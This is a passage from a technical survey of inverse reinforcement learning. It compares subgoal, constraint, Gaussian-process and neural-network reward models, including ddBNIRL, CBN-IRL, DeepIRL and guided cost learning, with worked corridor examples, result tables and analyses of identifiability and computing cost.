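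The spatial version did best over 100 runs. It kept its lead even when many states had rewards and the demonstrator was no longer heading for a few isolated places. The original BNIRL and its extended version both did clearly worse than ddBNIRL, which suggests that using distance while looking for subgoals matters.

Šošić and colleagues also used movements recorded on a KUKA robot arm. The spatial version could represent movements that did not cross themselves. Others, such as a flower drawn in overlapping strokes, needed the temporal version, because only timing separates the strokes where they overlap. The smoother segments helped more on these noisy recordings than in simulation. Across the experiments, the researchers found that ddBNIRL located subgoals much more accurately than BNIRL, and they credit both the new likelihood and the new prior.

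Because ddBNIRL gives a probability for every action in every state, it can also request demonstrations where its predictions are least certain. In 200 runs on the random environments, choosing states by any of three uncertainty measures required fewer demonstrations than choosing them at random. ddBNIRL still requires discrete states and actions, although the approximations Michini and colleagues developed for BNIRL should also work here.

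### Skills with rewards of their own

Other methods describe the order of goals with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent's current goal is hidden and changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. Such a model has to learn the probability of moving from each goal to every other goal or staying on the same one, which makes 25 probabilities for five goals. ddBNIRL avoids this by assuming only that nearby steps or states tend to share a subgoal.

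*Nonparametric Bayesian Reward Segmentation for Skill Discovery Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) uses a hidden Markov model to find skills that recur across demonstrations. Each skill has its own reward function. The prior is a beta process, which gives every skill its own probability of appearing in a demonstration. Averaging over those probabilities gives the Indian buffet process, with demonstrations as the customers and skills as the dishes.

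This prior suits demonstrations that share only some of their skills. One driver may cruise and overtake while another cruises and parks, and both recordings then help to estimate the reward for cruising. A mixture like DPM-BIRL would have to put the two recordings in the same cluster or in different ones. Under the buffet process with α = 3, the expected number of skills is three per demonstration and about nine different skills across ten demonstrations.

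A reward function can express much more than a one-state subgoal can, for example by penalising collisions while rewarding speed. BNIRL solves all its planning problems in advance, but a method that lets a skill have any reward function cannot. Šošić and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of the approach by Ranchod and colleagues, since every step of the sampler involves several rounds of IRL.

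### Recent work that fixes the number of goals

In some recent methods for goals that change within a demonstration, the user once again chooses the number of rewards, K, by hand. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) criticises nonparametric methods for scaling poorly. It uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the past, to estimate which of the K rewards the agent is pursuing at each step.

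The summary helps when a switch depends on what has built up over time. In one simulated test, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM recovered the values for giving up, the second goal, more accurately than any other method tested, with an error of 5.60 against 6.12 for a model without memory. On the original goal, however, a method with a single reward had a lower error than PRISM (2.06 against 2.40), so the accompanying claim that PRISM did best on both goals is wrong.

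PRISM also best predicted the behavior of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 positions. With K = 3, the rewards corresponded to seeking water, returning home and exploring. PRISM's average log likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL, a 2025 method by Ke and colleagues. The next table shows how this score changed with K for the mice and for recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely.

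| K | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The score improves with every added reward, so it can't be used to choose the number of rewards. The researchers chose K = 4 for the robot because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. A prior on the number of rewards would make that trade-off explicit, although the number it favours could also be wrong, as with the mixtures of experts.

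### Subgoals with local constraints

A list of subgoal locations cannot specify how the agent should move between them. For example, a robot that slides a clamp along a pipe has to keep the clamp centred and aligned the whole way. BNIRL could approximate this only with many subgoals along the pipe, and those subgoals would not work for a pipe of another shape.

At the 2019 Conference on Robot Learning, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented a version of BNIRL that attaches constraints to each subgoal. Their method, CBN-IRL, learns from a single demonstration. A constraint requires a feature to stay close to its average in that part of the demonstration:

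|feature − average| ≤ ζ

For example, if the clamp's tilt averages 2° along the pipe and ζ is 3°, the robot can tilt it by at most 5° there. The constraint applies only during its own subgoal, so the clamp can move freely on its way to the pipe. In the planning problem, moves into states that break the constraint have probability zero.

The sampler draws each subgoal together with its constraints. Five features would allow 32 combinations of constraints, so Park and colleagues consider only two options for each segment, which are no constraints at all or a constraint on every feature that stays steady over time. They also solve the planning problems in advance for a range of possible averages. (The published rule for redrawing subgoals adds up probabilities that it should multiply, the same error as in Michini and How's paper.)

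Park and colleagues gave each method one simulated demonstration with a straight pipe, then tested it on four pipes, with 100 random starting positions for each. All the methods used the same program to turn what they had learned into a smooth path. The table shows the number of successes. BNIRL and CBN-IRL each appear twice, once with settings that produced few subgoals and once with settings that produced many.

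| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL, few subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BNIRL, many subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBN-IRL, 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| CBN-IRL, 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

Extra subgoals did not help BNIRL on the new pipes, while two subgoals with constraints were enough for CBN-IRL. This is strong evidence that constraints transfer better than waypoints in this task. But the features already included the clamp's distance from the centre of the pipe and its angle to the pipe, so CBN-IRL only had to learn that both should stay steady. The researchers also supplied points along each pipe to help build the map of possible movements.

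A real UR5 robot arm passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard, after learning each task from one demonstration in a simpler simulated setting. Park and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot.

Learning constraints from a single demonstration is risky because a feature may stay steady by chance. If the demonstrator happened to hold a tool at the same height throughout, CBN-IRL could treat that height as a requirement. A second demonstration at another height would show that the first height was not required.

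### How people divide what they see

People also have to infer the subgoals behind other people's actions. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) tested whether a nonparametric subgoal model predicts these inferences.

Their 29 participants, all adults in the United States, watched workers move through a simulated warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had one destination and one or two lists of items to collect on the way. A list held one to three items, each from a different row. Workers could also pick up other items that added no steps to the route, so passing an item did not prove it was on the list. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and judged how many lists there were and what was on them.

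The model assigns every path a sequence of subgoals and uses the Chinese restaurant process to group paths that share a sequence. Its customers are whole paths, as in DPM-BIRL, rather than single steps, as in BNIRL. With α = 0.015, the prior probability that all eight paths share one sequence is about 96%, so the model adds a second sequence only when the paths provide good evidence for it.

Nakahashi and colleagues compared the share of participants who chose each list with the probability that each of four models gave it.

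| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric subgoal model | groups paths that share a list | 0.973 |
| Independent | analyses each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | assumes that every item passed was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | counts how many paths are compatible with a list | 0.267 |

The comparison with the independent model is the most informative, because that model differs from the nonparametric one only in that it doesn't combine evidence across paths. In one job, workers passed item 1 on some paths and item 3 on the others, always without a detour. No single path shows that the worker wanted either item. But if an efficient route has a one in three chance of passing a given item, eight such routes in a row would all pass it in only one of 6,561 cases. Participants and the nonparametric model both inferred one list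 with item 1 and another with item 3.

The correlation of 0.973 probably overstates how closely the model matches human reasoning, because the rules allow 63 possible lists per job and both people and the model can easily dismiss most of them. Participants also learned in advance that workers followed lists, so the experiment does not show that people would look for subgoals without being told.

In a second, simulated experiment, a helper used the model to guess which item a worker needed and fetched it. After observing a few paths, the helper did almost as well as one given the true lists, and its results varied less than those of helpers using the other models. But the simulated workers always took optimal routes and picked their lists at random. Nakahashi and colleagues point out that real people would tend to choose the more efficient of two subgoal sequences, which the Dirichlet process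 does not account for.

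## Neural-network rewards and the move away from kernels

Most researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations now represent the reward as a neural network. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) trained such a reward with the maximum-entropy likelihood and compared it with GPIRL in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they later expanded and renamed *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like GPIRL, their method, DeepIRL, solves a planning problem at every training step. A year later, guided cost learning removed that requirement and was used to learn neural rewards on real robots.

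### From state visits to network weights

If moves always succeed, the maximum-entropy model gives a path the probability exp(R)/Z. R is the total reward along the path, and the normalising term Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible path. For N demonstrations from the same starting state,

log P(D|r) = (total reward of the demonstrations) − N log Z

Raising the reward of state s slightly raises the first part in proportion to the number of demonstrated visits to s. The derivative of log Z is the average number of visits to s over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. The two parts together give

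∂ log P(D|r) / ∂r(s) = (demonstrated visits to s) − (expected visits to s)

where both counts cover N paths. A network computes the reward as f(x, θ), where x is the state's feature vector and θ stands for the weights. By the chain rule,

∂ log P(D|r) / ∂θ = Σ (demonstrated visits − expected visits) × ∂f(x, θ)/∂θ, summed over states

Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network, carries the difference in visits back from the last layer to the first. GPIRL starts from the same difference but passes it through its kernel matrices.

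Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient for random transitions, with later visits discounted. They also point out that part of the model's justification depends on the reward being linear. In that case, the maximum-entropy policy is the most random one that matches the demonstrator's average features, but no equivalent result holds for a neural network. They note that the method still appears to work well in practice.

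DeepIRL also includes the log of a prior on the weights, so it returns a MAP estimate, as GPIRL does. A Gaussian prior adds −λθ to the gradient, which pulls every weight towards zero. (The published formula omits the minus sign. An implementation that copied it while maximising the log posterior would push the weights away from zero.)

### One training step on three states

In the three-cell corridor, suppose an agent starts at L and makes two moves, and the only demonstration goes from L to M to R. The single feature x is the number of steps from L, and there is no discounting. The network has one hidden unit:

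r = vσ(wx)

Here σ is the same sigmoid as in GPIRL's warped kernel. The weights start at w = 0 and v = 2, and since σ(0) = 0.5, every cell initially has a reward of 1.

The agent can follow five paths: L-L-L, L-L-M, L-M-L, L-M-M and L-M-R. With equal rewards, each has probability 1/5. The table counts the cells the agent arrives in and follows the calculation for w.

| Cell | x | Demonstrated visits | Expected visits | Difference | ∂r/∂w | Product | Reward after the step |
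|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.38 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.66 |

The products add up to 0.8, so a step of size 1 raises w from 0 to 0.8. The derivative for v is zero because every ∂r/∂v is 0.5 and the differences cancel. The new rewards raise the probability of the demonstrated path from 0.20 to 0.32.

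The reward at M rises even though its visits already matched, because M and R share the weight w. Changing w cannot lower the reward at L, because x is zero there. A network therefore generalises according to its design and current weights, whereas a kernel specifies in advance how strongly any two rewards should move together.

Larger environments have too many paths to list, so DeepIRL computes the expected visits to each state by finding the soft value function and then following the resulting policy forward. This requires known transition probabilities.

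### What it costs to evaluate the reward

After training, computing a state's reward takes one pass through the network. Training on more demonstrations may change the weights but not their number, so the pass takes the same time. GPIRL usually needs more inducing points as the demonstrations become more varied, which makes computing a reward slower.

Wulfmeier and colleagues state that the time GPIRL takes for each query grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. This overstates the computation needed after training, because GPIRL can compute K⁻¹u once and store it. With 1,000 inducing points, predicting the reward at a new state then requires 1,000 kernel values and no matrix inversion. During training, the cubic computation does recur because the kernel keeps changing.

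The amount of computation the network needs is also constant only while its design stays the same. Wulfmeier and colleagues recommend adding layers and units as data accumulate, so that the network can fit more complex rewards, and they chose their own design by checking the likelihood of held-out demonstrations. The user therefore adjusts the model's complexity by hand, whereas a nonparametric prior is meant to adjust it automatically.

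Networks can also replace some hand-made features. Applying the same network to the features of every grid cell is a convolution with a window one cell wide. With a wider window, the first layer can also take neighbouring cells as input. In binary world, for example, a convolutional layer with a 3×3 window can take the coloured map as input, and if its nine weights are equal, it counts the blue cells. In objectworld, the reward depends on objects up to three cells away, and three stacked 3×3 layers cover the necessary 7×7 window.

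The first version of the paper left convolutional layers to future work, and the final version added them. Gleave and Toyer describe the result as learning gridworld rewards from pixels. The designer still chooses the window size and the number of layers, but no longer has to know which distances or colour patterns matter.

### DeepIRL against GPIRL

Wulfmeier and colleagues report that their method matched the best existing methods on established benchmarks and clearly outperformed them on binary world. They used a network with two hidden layers of three sigmoid units each. The demonstrator in objectworld followed the optimal policy but took a random action 30% of the time.

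On the 32 × 32 objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and DeepIRL matched it only when given more. This was true with both numerical distances and yes/no features. With 64 demonstrations and two colours, both methods recovered the reward much better than linear maximum-entropy IRL. Wulfmeier and colleagues plot the expected value differences but do not state where the curves meet.

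Another experiment kept the number of demonstrations at 64 and added irrelevant colours. DeepIRL and GPIRL both coped fairly well, but DeepIRL showed signs of overfitting when its rewards were transferred to new worlds with numerical distances. The network used its spare capacity to fit the irrelevant colours, which GPIRL's relevance weights are designed to suppress.

The evidence for DeepIRL's advantage is stronger on binary world. With 128 demonstrations, DeepIRL recovered the reward map accurately, while GPIRL made errors on unseen colour patterns and needed more demonstrations to do well. BNP-FIRL, whose conjunctions are poorly suited to counting, also did badly.

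Binary world suits this particular network very well. If c is the number of blue cells, three sigmoid units can represent the reward almost exactly:

r = σ(10(c − 3.5)) − 2σ(10(c − 4.5)) + σ(10(c − 5.5))

This gives 0.98 for four blue cells, −0.98 for five and nearly zero for most other counts. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a network with only 46 parameters, including biases. It still had to learn from the demonstrated actions that all nine cells count equally, so the result is good evidence that networks can learn useful features.

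The experiments used small synthetic grids with known transition probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues argued that networks are faster for large problems, but they reported no running times. They also did not compare DeepIRL with a deep Gaussian process, since DGP-IRL appeared later that year. Jin and colleagues argued that most deep networks need too much data to be practical for IRL, but the binary-world result suggests that very small ones do not.

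### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) points out that researchers had previously applied neural rewards only to small, synthetic problems. Levine and Abbeel had each worked on Gaussian process rewards before. Their method keeps the maximum-entropy model but estimates the partition function Z from sampled paths, so it can train a reward without a model of the environment.

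If q(τ) is the probability density with which the method samples path τ, and R(τ) is the path's total reward, the estimate from M samples is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for some paths being more likely to be sampled than others. Finn and colleagues write the formula with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

With the new rewards in the corridor example, the true Z is 65.8. If the method samples all five paths with equal probability, L-L-L contributes exp(2.00)/0.2 = 36.9 and L-M-R contributes exp(3.04)/0.2 = 104.9. A sample containing both paths gives an estimate of 70.9, and a sample containing L-L-L twice gives 36.9. The ideal q is the model's own distribution over paths, because every sample then gives exactly 65.8.

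For a robot arm, random movements almost never come close to a good path, so a fixed q works badly. Guided cost learning improves q and the reward together by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current controller and record a few paths.
2. Add them to the earlier samples, and use the gradient of the estimated likelihood to update the network.
3. Improve the controller slightly for the new reward, with a limit on how much it may change.

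The controller uses linear models of the robot's movement, fitted to the recorded paths at each time step. It therefore takes a small step towards a good policy instead of solving the whole planning problem for every candidate reward.

When sample batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to include demonstrations in the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, the network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations while the estimate of Z, which comes from other paths, hardly changes, so the objective has no maximum.

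They also found the usual penalty on weights too weak for such flexible rewards, and added two penalties on how the cost changes over time. One discourages sudden changes in the cost's slope. The other, for tasks with a clear end point, is meant to make the cost fall steadily during a demonstration, though the published formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. Both penalties partly act as a prior, but they describe progress along a path, not which states should have similar rewards.

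Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot that had to put a plate in a dish rack or pour almonds into a cup, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates for their method and relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that also samples paths but does not adapt q. The last column gives the success rates after the robot learned a new controller from the finished reward.

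| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Guided cost learning, reward reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic reward | 0% | 0% | – |

The pouring results show that a flexible reward was necessary, but the learned reward worked well only near its training conditions. Finn and colleagues got better results by continuing to learn the reward while training the controller for each new cup position. This is useful for training a robot, but it gives up much of the transfer that makes a reward more valuable than a policy.

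Finn and colleagues still could not learn rewards directly from raw pixels, because too many rewards fitted the data. For the pouring task, they first trained a separate network to find useful points in camera images. They did not compare their method with a Gaussian process, because they chose earlier methods that could work without a model of the robot.

Gleave and Toyer add that the path model behind guided cost learning is sound only for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, it can treat a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose with a small penalty. In their example, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 or −100 with equal probability. The penalty for assuming the good outcome is only log 2, or 0.69, so the model may predict that a sensible agent will take the shortcut even when a safe route exists.

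### Neural rewards in later work

Adversarial methods also learn a reward and a policy together. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to distinguish. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that adversarial IRL (AIRL) obtains a more robust reward by combining this idea with reward shaping, which adjusts the reward without changing the optimal policy. These methods remain standard baselines. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL on simulated control tasks, using small networks with two layers of 16 units.

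The largest application in this line of work is route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes rewards for a road network with 200 million states. The method uses a soft policy for the first steps of a route and a fast shortest-path search for the rest. Worldwide, 49.6% of its driving routes exactly matched the traveller's choice, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed system. The next table compares forms of the reward in a smaller set of cities. The sparse reward has a separate parameter for each road segment. A lower negative log likelihood is better.

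| Reward | Exact match, driving | Negative log likelihood, driving | Exact match, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.5% | 3.93 | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 | 50.0% |
| Sparse | 49.3% | 26.75 | 54.1% |
| Neural network and sparse | 50.3% | 2.88 | 55.6% |

Replacing the linear reward with a network added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Separate parameters for road segments added about four, probably because they captured local facts missing from the features. That gain does not transfer to new roads, because each parameter applies to only one segment. The network was more useful for predicting probabilities, since it removed the sparse reward's very poor likelihood.

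Neural rewards are also used with language models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. The transitions are then known and deterministic, which avoids the problem with lucky outcomes. In models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, IRL matched or slightly improved on ordinary fine-tuning while producing more varied text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on demonstrations already learns an implicit reward for every token. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses adversarial IRL to infer rewards for the steps of an expert's reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a model against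 a judge whose assessment is the only reward.

Some recent work moves back towards simpler rewards without returning to kernels. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns an explicit reward from a small set of features of each response. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) criticise traditional IRL for producing black-box rewards, and have a language model write the reward as code that people can inspect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) divides the problem into standard prediction tasks, for which the user can choose any suitable model.

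### Have neural networks overtaken Gaussian processes?

Neural networks have clearly replaced Gaussian processes as the more widely used reward model, especially for large problems. Gaussian processes are now used mainly in Bayesian work, and Zhou and colleagues still present one as the reward model in their 2025 review. There is much less evidence that networks are more accurate. In the direct comparison from 2015, GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method, did better on objectworld with few demonstrations, while the network did better on binary world. A deep Gaussian process also learned binary world. Neither the robot experiments nor the Google Maps study included a Gaussian process.

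The need to reduce computation explains more of the shift, although two separate savings are involved. Networks avoid the growing kernel matrix, which matters when a complex reward needs many inducing points. Guided cost learning avoids repeated planning, which often takes more computation, but it does this through sampling rather than through the network. Finn and colleagues say their method could use other forms of reward, so in principle it could also train a Gaussian process.

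Networks also had an advantage with raw inputs. A standard kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it can assign low similarity to two scenes that differ only by a slight shift in an object's position. A network can learn which features to compare, and a designer can adapt its layers to images or text. The early robot results show that networks did not learn the right features automatically, but they offered a way to make progress that a fixed kernel did not.

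Software also helped the move to neural networks. Finn and colleagues note that their training procedure is easy to implement with most neural network libraries. These libraries let researchers change the design of the reward without deriving new gradients by hand, and use hardware built for large matrix calculations. These are good reasons to choose a network, but they do not show that it needs less data or learns a better reward.

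Moving from kernels to neural networks also gave up a prior stated directly in terms of reward functions. After the training step in the corridor, the network gives an unseen state at x = 5 a reward of 1.96, higher than any cell in the corridor, with no indication that this value is uncertain. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 would have almost returned to its prior there. A Gaussian prior on network weights does not give such a simple rule for distant states.

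The move to neural networks also removed GPIRL's relevance weights, which a person could inspect feature by feature, because a network spreads each feature's influence over many weights. It is less clear that the move sacrificed uncertainty estimates, since GPIRL never used its variance. But a Gaussian process offers a direct starting point for estimating uncertainty, and Bajgar and colleagues observe that methods applied at real-world scale generally learn only a point estimate.

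Several techniques restore some of this uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares ensembles of reward networks with randomly switching off units in the last layer, and *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) presents a general method that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Variational methods can also put a distribution on the reward itself, but AVRIL, the method in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is overconfident because it ties the rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL avoids this by keeping the Q-values uncertain, so putting a kernel on top of the network is one of the most promising ways to make up for the loss of kernels.

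## What each prior costs and what it buys

The nonparametric methods all let the model grow with the data, but they differ in which part grows. The table compares these methods and DeepIRL, whose model has a fixed size. The last column gives a small data set from which each method learned successfully.

| Method | What can grow | Supplied by hand | Main computing cost | Output | Data that sufficed |
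|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | shape of one reward | features | planning at every step, kernel matrices | point estimate | 16 paths of 8 steps |
| Local method for continuous control | shape of one reward | smooth features, model of the dynamics | a linear system per path, kernel matrices | point estimate | 8 paths of a simulated arm |
| Preference graphs | shape of one reward per action | features | matrices over the observed states | point estimate with a variance | actions in 30 of 60 states |
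| DGP-IRL | shape of the reward and its features | raw features, number of learned features | planning at every step, kernel matrices | point estimate | 128 demonstrations |
| QVIRL | shape of one reward, within the network's limits | network design, reward kernel, η | training the network | approximate posterior | 5 paths of 5 steps |
| BNP-FIRL | number of composite features | yes/no features with thresholds | planning for almost every proposal | posterior samples | 200 steps of driving |
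| DPM-BIRL | number of rewards | features, α, η | planning for new and updated rewards | posterior samples | 9 paths of 40 steps |
| BNIRL, ddBNIRL | number of subgoals | cluster settings, η | planning once per candidate | posterior samples | 75 steps (BNIRL) |
| CBN-IRL | number of subgoals with constraints | features to constrain | planning in advance | posterior samples | 1 demonstration |
| DeepIRL | nothing | features or a map, network design | planning at every step | point estimate | 64 demonstrations |

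Each paper chose its own task and measure of success, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. CBN-IRL and QVIRL learned from the least data, but they were also tested under the most favorable conditions. CBN-IRL's features already suited its task, and QVIRL's small gridworlds matched its prior and likelihood.

The variance that Qiao and Beling attach to their point estimate is less informative than it looks, because it depends on which states the observer saw but not on what the demonstrator did there. Their algorithm calculates how precisely the observed actions determine the rewards, but uses this only to choose the kernel settings. Including this quantity in the variance formula would let the actions affect the variance.

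### What behaviour can identify

Arora and Doshi count sensitivity to prior knowledge among the main challenges of IRL. Some of this sensitivity would remain even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model exactly and that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state. For any function v of the state, the reward

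r(s, a) = log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

then produces exactly the observed behaviour, with v as its soft value function. Behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. In an objectworld with 1,024 cells and five actions, this kind of reward has 5,120 entries, and a perfect record of behaviour fixes only 4,096 independent quantities.

Most methods in the table avoid much of this problem by assuming the reward depends only on the state. In the three-cell corridor, the log odds of moving from L to M rather than staying at L are γ(V(M) − V(L)). The choices at M give V(R) − V(M) in the same way. The observer can therefore recover all the soft values, and from them the rewards, up to a constant.

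In some environments, behaviour does not identify a state-only reward, even up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that, when moves always succeed, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of linked states connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has to move at every step. L and R are linked because the agent chooses between them at M, but M is linked to nothing because an agent leaving L or R can only go to M. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at M and subtracting 10 at both ends changes none of the agent's choices, so rewards of 0, 0, 1 and −10, 9, −9 at L, M and R produce identical behaviour however long the observer watches. If the agent is later allowed to stand still, it will stop at R under the first set of rewards and at M under the second.

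Real data are far from a complete record of the expert's policy. In most of the cells they visit, the 16 demonstrations that were enough for GPIRL show only one action, not the probabilities of all five. They show no action in at least 896 other cells, so the rewards there have to come from the prior.

Demonstrations can leave much of the reward undetermined, as gridworld tests by Bajgar and colleagues show. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of 64 cells, and the researchers scored policies under all the rewards that remained plausible according to a slow, accurate sampler. The policy that was optimal for the true reward averaged 64, while the policy based on the sampler's mean reward averaged 112. Under the worst tenth of those rewards, they scored −4 and 60, respectively. The truly optimal policy did badly because it crossed cells that the demonstrations gave no information about, and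 many plausible rewards penalized those cells.

### Two kernels that agree until the environment changes

Suppose cell R in the corridor has a red mat (feature A) and a lamp (feature B), while L and M have neither. The demonstrator walks to R and stays there. GPIRL has two inducing points, and it learns a reward of 0 for the one with neither feature and 1 for the one with both.

One kernel gives feature A a relevance weight of 4 and feature B a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. The two features always occur together in this corridor, so both kernels give the two inducing points the same correlation, exp(−2) = 0.14. The prior, likelihood and best rewards are therefore the same under both kernels, and more demonstrations in the same corridor cannot distinguish the two.

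In a new corridor, the mat is at L and the lamp is at R. The table lists the rewards predicted by these two kernels and by two others that use both features.

| Weights on A and B | Reward for A alone | Reward for B alone | From M, the agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | the mat |
| 0, 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | the lamp |
| 2, 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | either |
| 8, 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | either |

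If the demonstrator only wanted the mat, the agent behaves optimally with the first kernel, but with the second it goes to the lamp and earns 0 instead of 9.

A linear reward also leaves unclear whether the mat or the lamp matters, but it cannot represent the last row, where each feature adds almost no reward without the other. The more flexible prior can fit the same walk in more ways, so the result depends more on how the prior ranks them. GPIRL's penalty on relevance weights favors either single-feature kernel over the kernel with weights of 2 by about 1.8 to 1, and over the one with weights of 8 by about 15 to 1. The demonstrations contribute nothing to the first ratio and almost nothing to the second. Levine and colleagues chose the penalty for its results on their own tasks, which provide no evidence about how the mat and the lamp affect reward.

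Reporting the variance would not expose the problem either. Under the first kernel, a cell with only the mat is identical to the cell the demonstrator chose, so its variance is zero. An accurate measure of uncertainty would have to average over kernels. An easier check is to fit the reward with several kernels and compare the resulting policies in the environment where the agent will work.

Demonstrations in a different setting help much more than repeating them in the same one. In the new corridor, a single step from M towards the mat is 5.5 times as probable under the first kernel as under the second, using the Boltzmann model with η = 1. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their combined behaviour identifies even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. They add that in practice the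 environments should differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. One large random world can provide similar variety if its features occur in many combinations.

### Where the computing time goes

Computing a likelihood usually requires a statistical step, which builds and inverts kernel matrices or moves items between clusters, and a planning step, which computes how an agent with the proposed reward would act. Which step takes more computation depends on the problem.

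In a 32 × 32 objectworld, each of five actions can lead to about five cells, so one sweep of value iteration takes 1,024 × 5 × 5 = 25,600 multiplications. With γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps reduce the error to about 0.003% of its initial value. Inverting the kernel matrix for 128 inducing points takes about 128³ = 2.1 million multiplications, and comparing all the states and inducing points on four distances takes another 0.6 million. The table gives the totals for one optimisation step of GPIRL, ignoring constant factors.

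| Problem | Planning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 states, 128 inducing points, 4 features | 2.6 million | 2.7 million |
| The same with 128 yes/no features | 2.6 million | 21 million |
| 1,024 states, all of them inducing points, 4 features | 2.6 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1 million states, 128 inducing points, 4 features | 2.5 billion | 0.5 billion |

At the size Levine and colleagues used, planning and the kernel calculations take about the same amount of computation. Planning takes 2,500 multiplications per state in this example (actions times next states times sweeps), while comparing a state with the inducing points takes 512 (points times features). The work of inverting the kernel matrix does not depend on the number of states, so planning takes more computation than the kernel in large environments with short feature lists. The kernel takes more when the reward needs many inducing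 points or the feature list is long. Planning also takes longer with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, because value iteration then needs about ten times as many sweeps for the same accuracy.

Methods that sample clusters or features do nearly all their arithmetic in planning. Suppose DPM-BIRL has 30 paths of 40 steps in this objectworld, three clusters and α = 1. One sweep of its sampler proposes about one new reward and updates three, so it solves roughly four planning problems, which takes 10 million multiplications. Scoring each path once takes only about 6,000. Computing the gradients, which is also part of planning, requires inverting a matrix over all the states and could add a billion multiplications per cluster. BNP-FIRL makes about 1,150 proposals per sweep and could need almost 3 billion multiplications. BNIRL would need about 330 million to prepare 128 candidate subgoals, and would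 then mostly look up stored values.

Clustering itself takes little computation, but it determines how often the planner runs. A sampler that takes ten times as many sweeps to find a good new cluster also solves about ten times as many planning problems. In DPM-BIRL, a better way of proposing new rewards could therefore save more time than a faster planner.

When a method avoids planning, inverting the kernel matrix can become the largest computation. The local method in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* solves a linear system for each path instead of planning. With 16 paths of 100 steps and two controls, solving these systems directly takes about 130 million multiplications, which is manageable even without the faster version that treats the dynamics as linear. But if every demonstrated step is an inducing point, inverting the 1,600 × 1,600 kernel matrix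 takes about 4 billion.

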